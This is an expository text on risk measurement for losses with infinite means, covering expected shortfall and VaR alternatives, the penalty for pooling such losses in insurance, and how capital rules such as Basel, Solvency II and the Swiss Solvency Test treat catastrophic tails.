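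Even a finite expected shortfall can depend mostly on losses nobody has seen. With α = 1.1, about two-thirds of the 99% expected shortfall comes from losses with a probability below 1 in 10,000. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026), which uses "conditional value-at-risk" to mean expected shortfall, reports that if a model misplaces a small probability ε, the resulting error can be proportional to ε^(λ/(1+λ)), where 1+λ is the highest power of the loss known to have a finite average. If λ is 0.1, making ε a thousand times smaller cuts the possible error by only about half.

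When the mean is infinite, expected shortfall calculated directly from a record of losses is always finite but tends to grow as the record gets longer, as any other sample average does. In the running example, the largest loss typically adds about $210 billion to the 99% expected shortfall in a record of 1,000 losses and about $2.1 trillion in a record of 10,000.

### Why coherent measures fail

Expected shortfall is popular partly because it is coherent. Philippe Artzner and colleagues introduced this term in 1999 for measures that meet four requirements, which Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures*, set out. For losses X and Y and a measure ρ, they are:

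- If X is never smaller than Y, ρ(X) is at least ρ(Y).
- Adding a certain loss of $1 million raises ρ by $1 million.
- Doubling a loss doubles ρ.
- ρ(X + Y) is no more than ρ(X) + ρ(Y), a property called subadditivity.

VaR meets the first three requirements but not always the fourth. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) points out that a firm that adds up the VaRs of its business units therefore cannot be sure that the total is an upper bound for the whole firm's VaR.

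Any coherent measure that depends only on a loss's distribution must be infinite when the average loss is infinite. To see why, cap the loss at H and take the average of n independent copies of the capped loss. By the third and fourth requirements, this average cannot be riskier than one capped loss. As n grows, the average approaches the expected value of the capped loss. That is a fixed amount of money, so its ρ is the amount itself. The ρ of one capped loss is therefore at least its expected value. (The limit requires a form of continuity, which these measures always have for bounded losses.)

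The uncapped loss is at least as large as the capped one, so its ρ must be at least as high, whatever H is. In the running example, the capped loss averages about $2 billion if H is $1 trillion and $20 billion if H is $100 trillion. These lower bounds on ρ grow without limit as H rises, so the uncapped loss cannot have a finite ρ.

The same holds for convex measures, a wider class that need not double when the loss doubles. Filipović and Svindland (2008) prove in *The Canonical Model Space for Law-invariant Convex Risk Measures is L1* that, under a mild continuity condition, a convex measure for bounded losses extends in exactly one way to all losses with a finite average. They conclude that this set of losses, called L1, is the natural domain for such measures. Koch-Medina and Munari (2014) add in *Law-invariant risk measures* that some convex measures stay finite only on a smaller class,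 so a finite average does not always guarantee a finite risk measure.

*Risk Measures for Non-Integrable Random Variables* (Delbaen, 2009) considers a collection of losses that includes, for each loss in it, all smaller losses and all losses with the same distribution. A risk measure of this kind can be finite for the whole collection only if every loss in it has a finite average. If the collection includes losses with a Cauchy distribution, whose tail index is one, the measure must be infinite for some losses in the collection.

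### Measures that stay finite

Chen and Wang look for usable alternatives among *distortion measures*, which change the probabilities before averaging. For a loss that cannot be negative, the formula is

ρ(L) = ∫ h(P(L > x)) dx, taken from x = 0 to infinity,

where h is an increasing function with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. If h(s) = s, the result is the ordinary average. To get a finite answer when the average is infinite, h must shrink small probabilities enough.

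Value at risk (VaR) at level p stays finite because its distortion function h is zero for every exceedance probability up to 1−p and one for every probability above it.

The median of the losses beyond the VaR is also a VaR, at a higher level. Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, call it *median shortfall* and give the formula

median shortfall at level p = VaR at level (1+p)/2.

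For p = 99%, this is the 99.5% VaR, which is $40 billion in the running example.

Range Value at Risk, which Cont and colleagues proposed, averages the VaR between two levels p and q:

Range VaR from p to q = (1/(q−p)) ∫ VaR at level u du, taken from u = p to u = q.

*Extreme-case Range Value-at-Risk under Increasing Failure Rate* (2025) notes that VaR and expected shortfall both belong to the Range Value-at-Risk family. Range Value-at-Risk approaches VaR as q approaches p and equals expected shortfall when q is 100%. In the running example, it is 1/[(1−p)(1−q)] million dollars.

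| Measure | Running example |
|---|---|
| VaR at 99% | $10 billion |
| Median shortfall at 99% | $40 billion |
| Range VaR, 99% to 99.5% | $20 billion |
| Range VaR, 99% to 99.9% | $100 billion |
| Range VaR, 99% to 99.99% | $1 trillion |
| Expected shortfall at 99% | infinite |

Range VaR rises tenfold each time the upper cutoff becomes ten times rarer. The cutoff now plays the role of the truncation point H, because Range VaR from 99% to q is exactly the expected shortfall beyond the 99% VaR after removing all losses above the VaR at q.

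The two limits still need different justifications. H is a claim that larger losses cannot happen, so evidence can prove it wrong. The level q is a decision about which losses a rule should cover, so a regulator can choose it without knowing the largest possible loss. But the regulator has to explain why the rule should stop at 99.9% rather than 99.99%, and cannot do that from the statistics of the loss.

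A distortion measure can also stay finite without a cutoff. One example is the expected value of the smallest of three independent losses drawn from beyond the 99% VaR, which corresponds to h(s) = (s/0.01)³ for probabilities up to 1% and h(s) = 1 above that. The smallest loss exceeds x only if all three do, so its tail index is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and its average is finite, at $30 billion. With four losses the average would be $20 billion, and with two it would be infinite. The number of losses has to be greater than 1/α, so choosing it requires being reasonably sure how fat the tail is.

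None of these finite measures is coherent. Cont and colleagues show that a weighted average of VaRs is coherent only if the weights never fall as the losses get worse. Each of the measures above reduces the weight of the very worst losses, and most set it to zero.

### The case for robustness

*Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) compares the dispute between VaR and expected shortfall to the old one between the median and the mean. The mean is more sensitive to extreme observations than the median is.

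Cont and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives from Société Générale. The 99% VaR is $8.9 million and the 99% expected shortfall is $9.3 million. Adding one loss of $20 million would raise the expected shortfall by about 12%, and adding one of $1 billion would raise it to about $108 million. In both cases the VaR would rise by at most 5%, to the next recorded loss.

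They call an estimate robust if a small change in the loss distribution causes only a small change in the estimate, however large the sample. They prove that an average of historical VaRs, weighted smoothly across levels, is robust only if it gives no weight to the levels closest to 0% and 100%. A coherent average must weight the worst losses, so it cannot be robust. *Loss-Based Risk Measures* (2011) describes this sensitivity to outliers as an unintended consequence of subadditivity.

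The same contrast appears if the model's probabilities are slightly wrong. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) considers adding a small chance ε of one enormous loss. A large enough loss can raise the average by any amount, however small ε is. VaR barely moves as long as ε is small compared with the probability of a loss beyond the VaR. In the running example, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance of a loss raises the 99% VaR from $10 billion to $10.2 billion, whether that loss is $1 trillion or $1 quadrillion.

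A robust estimate can still be imprecise. In a sample of 1,000 losses from the running example, the tenth largest is a natural estimate of the 99% VaR, and it has a 90% chance of falling between about $4 billion and $34 billion.

Robustness also requires an upper cutoff within the range of the data. Cont and colleagues note that if the probability beyond this cutoff is less than 1/n, where n is the number of observations, the estimate of Range VaR is indistinguishable from that of expected shortfall. With 1,000 losses, Range VaR up to 99.99% is therefore little better than an average of the ten worst losses.

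Fitting a curve makes it possible to estimate higher levels but reduces robustness. Cont and colleagues find that VaR calculated from a fitted normal distribution is even more sensitive to a huge loss than historical expected shortfall is. VaR from a fitted Pareto is less sensitive because the estimated tail index depends on the logarithms of the losses. If 100 losses give an α of 0.5 and a 99% VaR of $10 billion, adding one loss of $100 trillion raises the estimated VaR to about $21 billion.

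Yuen, Stoev and Cooley (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Inference for Extreme Value-at-Risk*, calculate upper and lower bounds for a portfolio's VaR at very high levels, because they consider data on extreme losses too scarce for conventional estimates. Kou and Peng suggest calculating median shortfall under several models and combining the results cautiously, for example by taking the highest. Replacing expected shortfall with a finite measure does not remove the uncertainty about α. In the running example, the 99% median shortfall is $40 billion, but it would be $1.9 billion if α were 0.7.

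### Can anyone check the forecast?

Kou and Peng also prefer median shortfall because it is easier to backtest, or check against later losses. If a bank's daily 99% VaR is right, losses should exceed it on about 2.5 of 250 trading days. Ten such days would be strong evidence that the VaR is too low. The same test works for median shortfall, which losses should exceed half as often. When Kou and Peng wrote, no comparable direct test existed for expected shortfall.

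To compare two forecasting methods, a regulator needs a scoring rule that gives the best average score to the correct forecast. A risk measure is *elicitable* if such a rule exists for it. For VaR at level p, the penalty for a forecast x is (1−p)(x−y) if the actual loss y is at or below x, and p(y−x) if it is above.

Kou and Peng prove that the only elicitable distortion measures are the ordinary average and VaR, which includes median shortfall. Range VaR and expected shortfall are therefore not elicitable. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) recommends expectiles, the only measures that are coherent, elicitable and dependent only on the loss distribution. An expectile balances the average amount by which losses exceed it against the average amount by which they fall short. If the mean is infinite, the average excess over any finite value is also infinite, so no expectile is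 finite.

When the mean loss is infinite, the expected VaR penalty is also infinite for every forecast. Scoring the logarithms of the forecast and the loss instead keeps the best forecast the same and, in the running example, makes the expected penalty finite.

Expected shortfall can be scored if the forecaster also reports VaR. Kou and Peng object that this joint score can reward the wrong forecaster. In their example, a bank that gets VaR right but understates expected shortfall by up to 45% scores better than a benchmark that gets expected shortfall right but understates VaR by the same percentage. The example shows that the joint score cannot rank forecasts by the accuracy of expected shortfall alone. It is a weaker objection to using the score to judge both numbers together, since the bank and the benchmark each get one of them wrong.

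The advantage in backtesting matters much less for yearly catastrophe losses than for daily trading, because losses exceed a correct yearly 99% VaR only about once a century. Even if the true chance of exceeding the forecast were 3% a year instead of 1%, there would still be a 22% chance that no loss would exceed it in 50 years.

Kou and Peng found a fairly modest difference between expected shortfall and median shortfall. They fitted two models to daily S&P 500 returns from 1980 to 2012, one with normal shocks and the other with fatter-tailed Student-t shocks. Switching to the Student-t model raised the 99% expected shortfall by 18% and the median shortfall by 14%. The gap would be far larger for catastrophe losses with a tail index near one.

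### What lies beyond the cutoff

The main objection to robust measures is that the outliers they resist may be the risk itself. A measure should ignore a $1 trillion loss in the data if it is a typing error, but ignoring a real catastrophe defeats the purpose. Suppose a second loss matches the running example up to $40 billion but can never exceed that amount. The two have the same 99% VaR and 99% median shortfall, although only the running example could produce a loss large enough to bankrupt a country.

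Kou and Peng reply that expected shortfall can miss huge losses too. In one version of their example, the losses beyond a VaR of $100 million average $130 million. That average is the same with a 1 in 88 chance of a $1 billion loss as with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 trillion loss, but only because the probability falls as the loss grows. If the probability stayed at 1 in 88, expected shortfall would rise with the size of the loss, while median shortfall would not.

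Taleb complains about professionals who say they know all about fat tails but have just used VaR in an analysis, and he advises, "don't give a pilot a faulty metric". VaR is valid as the loss that will be exceeded with a given probability, but it becomes a faulty metric when people treat it as the worst possible loss.

A firm can also exploit the cutoff. Suppose it promises to pay $5 billion if a particular event occurs. The next table shows the risk of this promise under each measure, ignoring the fee the firm receives.

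| Chance of the event | VaR, 99% | Median shortfall, 99% | Range VaR, 99% to 99.9% | Expected shortfall, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | $0 | $5 billion | $4.4 billion | $4.5 billion |
| 0.4% | $0 | $0 | $1.7 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.09% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $450 million |

If regulators use any of the first three measures, the firm can sell promises that pay out just rarely enough to need no capital. Expected shortfall detects all such promises, but only if the firm's other losses have a finite average. If the firm also holds the loss in the running example, its expected shortfall is infinite with or without the promise.

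This behaviour also undermines the argument that VaR is robust. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (2018) studies a firm that chooses its positions to minimise a risk measure and then finds that its model was slightly wrong. VaR has the poorest possible robustness in this setting, because the positions that minimise it have a jump in losses exactly at the chosen confidence level. In the table's first row, if the true chance of the event is 1.1% instead of 0.9%, the VaR rises from zero to $5 billion, while the expected shortfall rises only from $4.5 billion to $5 billion.

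The two results about robustness are compatible because Cont and colleagues take the positions as given. Their argument is persuasive for earthquakes and pandemics, whose size no firm can control, but much weaker for contracts that a firm can design around the cutoff.

Range VaR is a partial remedy. *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) describes the width of the range as a choice between VaR-like and expected-shortfall-like control. A wider range catches more of the hidden promises, but it also greatly raises the measured risk of a fat-tailed loss. Moving the upper cutoff from 99.9% to 99.99% would catch the promise in the table's last row, but would raise the Range VaR of the running example from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

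## Does pooling help when losses have no finite average?

A firm that faces a loss too large to bear usually tries to share it, most often through insurance. But if the average loss is infinite, sharing can make every participant worse off.

### Why pooling normally works

Suppose many firms each face an independent loss with an average of $1 million and a standard deviation of $3 million. If n of them split the total equally, each pays the average of the n losses. That payment still averages $1 million, but its standard deviation falls to $3 million divided by √n, which is $300,000 for 100 firms and $30,000 for 10,000. An insurer with 10,000 such customers can charge each a little more than $1 million and be almost certain of covering the claims.

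Pooling helps less as the tail gets fatter. If α is between 1 and 2, the average is finite but the standard deviation is infinite, and for large pools the spread shrinks in proportion to n^(1/α − 1). When α is 1.1, a pool of 10,000 narrows the spread by a factor of only about 2.3, compared with 100 when the standard deviation is finite.

When α is below one, the exponent is positive, so a larger pool has a wider spread. The Lévy distribution, one of Chen and Wang's examples, shows this exactly. A Lévy loss is $1 million divided by the square of a standard normal variable, and its tail index is 0.5, as in the running example. The sum of n independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as n² times a single loss, so their average has the same distribution as n times a single loss.

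The n² comes from random walks. The time a continuous random walk takes to first reach a height of 1 follows a Lévy distribution. To reach a height of n, the walk has to climb one unit n times, and the n climbing times are independent. A random walk takes about n² times as long to go n times as far, so the n climbing times add up to n² times a single climbing time.

A single Lévy loss has a median of $2.2 million and an 8% chance of exceeding $100 million. In a pool of 100, each member pays a median of $220 million and has a 68% chance of paying more than $100 million.

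### The diversification penalty

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved a similar result for Pareto losses. Let X and X₁, …, Xₙ be independent Pareto losses with the same minimum and the same α of one or less, and let θ₁, …, θₙ be shares that add up to 1. Then for every x,

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) ≥ P(X > x).

If at least two of the shares are positive, the inequality is strict above the minimum loss. A mix of losses is then more likely than a single loss to exceed any given amount above that minimum, which makes it worse in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

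The proof is short for equal shares of two losses. Start with α = 1 and a minimum of 1, so that a single loss exceeds x with probability 1/x. The average of the two exceeds x whenever either loss exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance that at least one of them does so is

2/(2x−1) − 1/(2x−1)² = (4x−3)/(2x−1)²,

which is greater than 1/x for every x above 1. A Pareto loss with a smaller α is a convex function of one with α = 1. In the running example, it is the square. The average of two squares is never less than the square of the average, so the result carries over.

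For two losses from the running example, the exact chance that the average exceeds x is √(2x−1)/x, compared with 1/√x for one loss. Averaging raises the median from $4 million to $7.5 million, the 90% VaR from $100 million to $199 million, and the 99% VaR from $10 billion to $20 billion. The theorem guarantees that VaR increases at every confidence level. Earlier results either covered special cases, such as two Pareto losses with α = 0.5, or applied only as the level approaches 100%.

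Chen and colleagues explain that pooling reduces the share each member pays of its own loss but also makes it pay when others suffer one. For these losses, the second effect always outweighs the first. Suppose that 100 firms each have $10 billion of their own funds and face one loss from the running example. Without pooling, each has a 1% chance of failing, so on average one fails. If they share the losses equally, there is about a 10% chance that all 100 fail.

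This cannot happen when losses have a finite average. A member's share of the pool has the same average as a single loss, and that average is the area under the exceedance curve. If the share were more likely than a single loss to exceed every level, its average would be higher.

The penalty grows gradually as α falls below one. As the confidence level approaches 100%, pooling n losses multiplies each member's VaR by n^(1/α − 1). The table gives this multiple for 100 losses.

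| α | Member's VaR, as a multiple of the VaR of one loss |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 1.1 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 100 |

If cyber losses have a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7, as the earlier estimates suggest, pooling 100 of them would multiply each member's VaR by between 7 and 22. For operational losses, Moscadelli's range of 0.7 to 1.2 means that the same pooling could multiply each member's VaR by about 7, cut it by about half, or have an effect somewhere in between.

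Partial diversification is also harmful. In *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove that the more evenly divided of two portfolios is more likely to exceed any given loss level. They compare evenness using majorization, a mathematical definition of how evenly a total is divided. In the far tail of the running example, splitting exposure 90/10 between two losses multiplies the VaR by 1.6, a 50/50 split doubles it, and an equal split among ten losses multiplies it by ten. For profits of this kind, however, such as the returns on some inventions, an equal split is best even for someone who is not risk-averse.

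### Unequal losses and real data

Real losses seldom have identical distributions, so Vincent compares splitting coverage between two losses with choosing one at random. A reinsurer could cover 30% of one loss and 70% of another, or draw lots with the same probabilities and cover one of them completely. Vincent gives conditions under which the split is more likely than the random choice to exceed any given level, even if the two losses have different distributions.

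In their work on risk exchange, Chen and colleagues examined the six business lines for which Moscadelli had estimated an infinite average loss. Assuming the losses were independent, they found that the VaR of the combined loss exceeded the sum of the six separate VaRs at every level they plotted between 95% and 99%. They conjecture that this holds for all such mixtures but have not proved it.

They also looked for the penalty directly in data, without fitting a curve. They rescaled 1,274 marine insurance losses (estimated α of 0.92) to a size similar to the Alberta wildfire costs, then paired the two sets. The VaR of the sum was greater than the sum of the VaRs at most levels up to about 98.5%. Above that, the usual benefit of diversification returned, as it must in any finite record, because recorded losses have a maximum.

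### Would firms share such losses?

Chen and colleagues then model a market in which each firm starts with some amount of one loss. Firms can pay each other to take over any part of any loss at a market price. Each firm minimises its own measure of risk, plus a cost for changing its total exposure. In equilibrium, no firm wants to change its position at the going prices, and together the firms still hold all the original losses.

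If losses are independent and follow the same infinite-mean Pareto distribution, each firm holds exactly one of the original losses in every equilibrium. Firms may swap whole losses but never split them. In the running example, if all firms use 99% VaR and trading is free, the price of taking on one loss is $10 billion. This equals the risk each firm assigns to the loss, so no firm gains by swapping.

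By contrast, when independent losses have a finite average and all firms measure risk by expected shortfall at the same level, there is an equilibrium in which the firms share every loss in proportion to their original exposures. A firm that started with three-quarters of the total exposure bears three-quarters of each loss.

Investors who start with no losses of their own can help even when the average is infinite, provided they tolerate risk better than the insurers do. Suppose insurers assign a risk of $10 billion to each loss, outside investors assign $6 billion, and both face the same costs, which rise with the square of the amount traded. If the insurers start with large enough positions, the price settles at $8 billion with one investor per insurer and at $7 billion with three. Each investor takes a share of only one loss. This reduces what each owner of that loss has to pay, without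 exposing them to other losses as pooling would.

### Large pools of bounded losses

These results assume that losses have no maximum. *The limits of diversification when losses may be large* (Ibragimov and Walden, 2007) shows that if losses do have a maximum, pooling can still hurt in small groups but eventually helps in large ones. The next table gives approximate figures for the running example, with and without a cap that counts any loss above $1 trillion as exactly $1 trillion.

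| Losses in the pool | Member's 99% VaR, no cap | Member's 99% VaR, capped losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 2 | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| 10 | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| 100 | $1 trillion | $15 billion |
| 1,000 | $10 trillion | $5.3 billion |
| 10,000 | $100 trillion | $2.9 billion |

With the cap, a pool needs more than about 200 independent losses before its members are better off than on their own. A higher cap would require a larger pool. Ibragimov and Walden calculate how high the cap must be to guarantee that pooling hurts. For symmetric losses with α = 0.85, they get about 2,700 times the 99% VaR for two losses and about 25,000 times for 35. They warn that these figures rest on rough bounds and that the true thresholds may be considerably lower. In the table, the cap is only 100 times the VaR of a single loss, and members of a pool of 100 are still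 worse off than on their own.

The confidence level matters too. At 99.95%, one capped loss has a VaR of $1 trillion, while an equal share of two has a VaR of about $500 billion. Pooling therefore makes the worst outcomes less likely even in a group of two. This is why someone who is risk-averse about losses of every size prefers pooling whenever losses are bounded. An insurer with limited liability has much less reason to care about those outcomes, because it cannot lose more than its own funds.

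### Why insurers may stay out

In *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden use fat tails and limited liability to explain why insurers may refuse to cover catastrophes. In their model, insurers may also stay out of the reinsurance market, even though it is large enough to share the risk fully. They call this a nondiversification trap.

The table suggests how a trap can arise. If ten insurers start a pool, each one's VaR rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. They would all gain from a pool of 1,000, but no small group has a reason to start one. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency might help coordinate the insurers. Their model shows that fat tails could keep insurers out of a market, but high costs or disagreement about the probabilities could too.

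### When losses are not independent

Dependence between losses normally makes pooling less useful, but when losses have an infinite average, it can make pooling less harmful. Yuen and colleagues compare independent losses with losses that always move together. For ten losses with α = 2, the VaR of the total at very high levels is about 3.2 times that of one loss if they are independent and ten times if they move together. For α = 0.5, it is 100 times if they are independent and ten times if they move together. Independence is worse in this second case because it gives ten chances of an enormous loss, rather than one loss multiplied by ten.

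Pooling still carries a penalty under several kinds of dependence between losses. Ibragimov and Prokhorov (2016), in *Heavy tails and copulas*, find that diversification does not reduce VaR for a large class of dependent losses with a tail index of one or less. Ibragimov and Walden, in *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, study losses that share common shocks. They find that if every loss is available to the pool, diversification is best when the averages are finite and harmful when the tails are extremely heavy.

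### Selling capped contracts

Insurers can avoid the penalty by capping the payment on each policy. Suppose an insurer covers only the first $100 million of a loss from the running example. The average payment is $19 million, the same as the saving from the barrier considered earlier, and its standard deviation is about $31 million. Pooling now reduces risk as usual. The 99% VaR per policy falls from $100 million for a single policy to about $27 million for 100 independent policies and $21 million for 1,000. An insurer that sells 1,000 policies at $22 million each has well under a 1% chance of paying out more than it collects.

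Because the average payment is finite, dependence between policies is dangerous again. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that makes all 1,000 policies pay in full. The average payment rises only to about $19.8 million, but the insurer now needs $100 million per policy, instead of about $22 million, to be 99.5% sure of covering its claims.

Each customer still has a 10% chance of a loss above the limit, and the average excess is infinite. Other insurers could cover the excess in layers, each with its own limit. The table shows how many independent policies an insurer needs in each layer to reduce the standard deviation of the average payment to a tenth of its expected value.

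| Part of the loss covered | Average payment | Independent policies needed |
|---|---|---|
| First $100 million | $19 million | 270 |
| $100 million to $10 billion | $180 million | 3,900 |
| $10 billion to $1 trillion | $1.8 billion | 40,000 |

Every layer has a finite average, but pooling the higher ones would take far more independent policies than an insurer could find. There are not 40,000 separate risks in the world that could each cost $1 trillion. Capped contracts can therefore make the lower part of a fat-tailed loss insurable, but much of the rest falls on the customers, their creditors, their victims or the government.

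## What does a capital requirement do about losses larger than the firm?

A firm that keeps part of a fat-tailed loss must pay for it from its own funds. Regulators set a minimum for those funds at banks and insurers, but they don't try to cover the worst case. The Basel Committee explains in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) that a bank could in theory lose its entire loan portfolio in one year, but holding capital against such an unlikely event would be inefficient. Supervisors instead choose how often they are willing to see a bank fail, and a model converts that frequency into a required amount of capital.

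### Four confidence levels

The EU's Solvency II directive, in its article *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets an insurer's required capital at the 99.5% value-at-risk of its own funds over one year, so losses should use up the capital about once in 200 years. For bank loans, the Basel Committee chose 99.9%, or once in 1,000 years, partly to leave room for errors in the banks' own estimates.

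The other two rules use expected shortfall. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, banks calculate the 97.5% expected shortfall of their trading positions every day. They look ten days ahead, or up to 120 days for positions that are hard to sell, and calibrate the result to the worst 12 months in a record going back at least to 2007. Swiss insurers need enough capital to cover the 99% expected shortfall over one year. FINMA's overview, *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, describes the test as comparing the capital an insurer has with the capital it needs.

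The table applies each measure to a Pareto loss with a minimum of $1 million, without adjusting for the different time horizons or subtracting expected losses.

| Rule | Measure | Capital if α = 2 | Chance of a larger loss if α = 2 | Capital for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvency II | 99.5% VaR | $14 million | 0.5% | $40 billion |
| Basel, loans | 99.9% VaR | $32 million | 0.1% | $1 trillion |
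| Basel, trading | 97.5% ES | $13 million | 0.6% | infinite |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 99% ES | $20 million | 0.25% | infinite |

A VaR rule fixes how often a firm fails but puts no limit on how much it then owes. A failed firm's average shortfall equals its capital if α is 2, and ten times its capital if α is 1.1.

An expected shortfall rule accounts for the size of the worst losses, but the failure rate depends on how fat the tail is. Under the Swiss rule, losses exceed the capital in about 0.38% of years if they are normally distributed, 0.25% if α is 2 and 0.07% if α is 1.1. At α = 1, no amount of capital satisfies the rule.

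Legislators can confuse the two measures. The Canton of Lucerne's *Risikotragendes Kapital (§ 22 Abs. 2)* defines the 99.5% expected shortfall as the average of the worst 1,500 of 300,000 simulated years, and adds that losses will stay below it in 199 years out of 200. That is the frequency for VaR, and losses exceed expected shortfall less often. The simulation would also give a finite average even when the true average is infinite. For the running example, most runs would give more than $100 trillion, and the figure would be very different each time.

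### Expected and unexpected losses

Regulators designed these rules assuming that the average loss is an ordinary business cost. The Basel Committee expects banks to cover average losses through prices and provisions, so capital has to cover only the gap between the average and the VaR. For existing business, Solvency II likewise requires capital only for unexpected losses.

This division makes no sense if the average loss is infinite, and it can be impractical even if the average is finite. In the running example with a maximum loss of $100 trillion, the average is $10 billion, slightly more than the 99% VaR. A firm that charged its customers for the expected loss would collect more than it paid out in about 99 years out of 100, and a competitor that ignored the tail could undercut it for decades.

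Loans avoid the problem because a bank cannot lose more than it has lent. The Basel formula also assumes that the state of the economy follows a normal distribution. For a loan to a large company with a 1% chance of default in an average year, the formula gives a default rate of about 14% in the worst year in 1,000. In the running example, by contrast, the worst loss in 1,000 is 250,000 times the median.

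An error in the tail index changes the failure rate less than it changes the capital. Suppose a bank estimates α at 0.6 when the true value is 0.5. Its 99.9% VaR, and so its capital, is $100 billion instead of $1 trillion, but losses exceed the capital about once in 316 years instead of once in 1,000. A supervisor who cares only about how often banks fail might tolerate that, but the people who pay for the failures are worse off because the bank holds $900 billion less capital.

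### Does extra capital make failure rare?

Regulators often add a safety margin by multiplying the risk measure. Kou and Peng describe the Basel II formula for trading books, which required a bank to hold at least three times its average 99% VaR over the previous 60 days, or the latest VaR if that was higher. If losses are normal, tripling the 99% VaR cuts the chance of a larger loss from 1% to less than one in 100 billion. If α is 3, the chance falls only to about 0.04%, and in the running example it falls only to 0.58%.

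*The Fundamental Review of the Trading Book and fat tails*, by Roos, examines the same issue for the newer rule based on expected shortfall. Roos calculates how often fat-tailed portfolios lose more than a given multiple of expected shortfall, and concludes that the capital requirements on their own would not prevent a large number of insolvencies.

If a bank holds twice the 97.5% expected shortfall for a ten-day period, its losses exceed its capital about once in 700,000 periods if they are normally distributed, and about once in 1,080 if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 3. With 25 such periods in a year, the Pareto case gives the bank roughly a 2.3% chance of failing each year, far above the 0.1% that the Basel Committee accepts for loans. The real figure should be lower, since the rule bases expected shortfall on a period of stress and a bank can cut its positions or raise money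 as losses mount, though both are hard to do in a crisis.

A tail index of 3 is plausible for trading. Chen and Wang note that returns on financial assets typically have a finite average but an infinite fourth or fifth moment, which implies an index no higher than about 4 or 5. *Expected shortfall estimation and capital coverage under overlapping scenarios* (2026) examines daily trading profits and losses that large European banks reported to the European Central Bank between 2014 and 2024. It finds tails consistent with those of its market data, which are fatter than a normal distribution's. But each estimate uses the worst 5% of a single year's trading days, or about 13 losses, so individual estimates are very imprecise.

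The trading rules also include a fallback for risks that a bank cannot model. The bank must propose a stress scenario, and if its supervisor rejects every scenario, it must use the maximum possible loss. This works for a bond, which can lose no more than its price, but not for a promise to cover someone else's losses without limit, because that promise has no maximum loss.

### Aircraft insurance under the Swiss rule

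Switzerland uses an expected shortfall rule for capital requirements. According to Chen and Wang, the regulator's 2021 standard model for non-life insurance gives most types of large damage claim a default tail index between 1 and 2, and some aircraft insurance an index of exactly 1. An index of 1 should make expected shortfall infinite, which they say is difficult to interpret as a capital reserve.

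An earlier technical document, FINMA (2007), shows how the Swiss regulator gets a finite number. It lists default indices for large claims, including 0.75 for finance and surety (guarantees that a customer will meet its obligations). Because contracts often set a maximum payment, it truncates the distribution for most types of claim. Only motor liability and compulsory accident insurance have no limit, and both have an index of at least 2. For finance and surety, each insurer estimates its own largest possible claim. The limits are guidelines, but an insurer that departs from them has to explain why.

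The next table shows how much the limit affects the 99% expected shortfall of an insurer that has one large claim a year, of at least 1 million Swiss francs (CHF), and pays the full limit on any claim above it.

| Largest possible claim | α = 1 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| CHF 1 billion | CHF 330 million | CHF 860 million |
| CHF 2 billion | CHF 400 million | CHF 1.3 billion |
| CHF 10 billion | CHF 560 million | CHF 2.6 billion |
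| No limit | infinite | infinite |

With an index of 1, doubling the limit adds only about CHF 70 million to the required capital, so an aircraft insurer can calculate its requirement without knowing the limit very precisely. With an index of 0.75, the insurer's own estimate of its largest claim matters much more, which is a concern because a lower estimate reduces the capital it must hold.

Limits on payouts have a large effect even when the average loss is finite. Swiss insurers share claims from floods, storms and other natural hazards through a pool, which at the time paid at most CHF 500 million per event. The Swiss Insurance Association fitted a tail index of 1.25 to 15 events in 22 years that each cost more than CHF 50 million. The expected shortfall for large events was CHF 880 million a year with the limit, compared with roughly CHF 10 billion when the same curve is used without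 it.

In the summer of 2005, insurers paid more than the contract limit to protect their reputations. FINMA's document requires no capital for such payments because insurers have no legal duty to make them. That is reasonable for a rule about insurers' solvency, but the limit does not reduce a flood's damage, and building owners bear the excess.

### Who pays when the firm cannot?

Contracts limit what a firm pays, and so does its own wealth. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but owe nothing more. A firm that cannot pay all the damages it owes is *judgment-proof*. According to *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025), victims then go without full compensation, and the firm has too little reason to prevent harm, because any damage beyond its wealth costs it nothing.

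Suppose a firm faces one loss a year from the running example and holds $40 billion, the 99.5% VaR when the loss has no maximum. The firm pays the loss up to $40 billion. Its expected payment is $399 million, by the same calculation as for the barrier that absorbed the first $100 million, even though the expected loss is infinite. If the loss has a maximum and the modeller removes the tail beyond it, the expected payment is slightly lower.

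| Largest possible loss | Expected loss | Firm's expected payment | Share that falls on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $359 million | 64% |
| $100 trillion | $10 billion | $395 million | 96% |
| No maximum | infinite | $399 million | practically all |

As the maximum loss rises from $1 trillion to $100 trillion, the expected loss grows tenfold, but the part the firm bears grows by only 10%, so its incentives hardly change. If a safeguard would halve the chance of any loss, the firm should be willing to pay about $180 million a year for it when the maximum is $1 trillion and $198 million when it is $100 trillion. The safeguard's value to society rises from $500 million a year to $5 billion. A different safeguard that capped every loss at $40 billion would be worth nothing to the firm.

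The owners would also lose the firm's future profits, and its managers would lose their jobs. Those are reasons to be careful, but the owners and managers would lose no more from a $40 trillion loss than from a $40 billion one.

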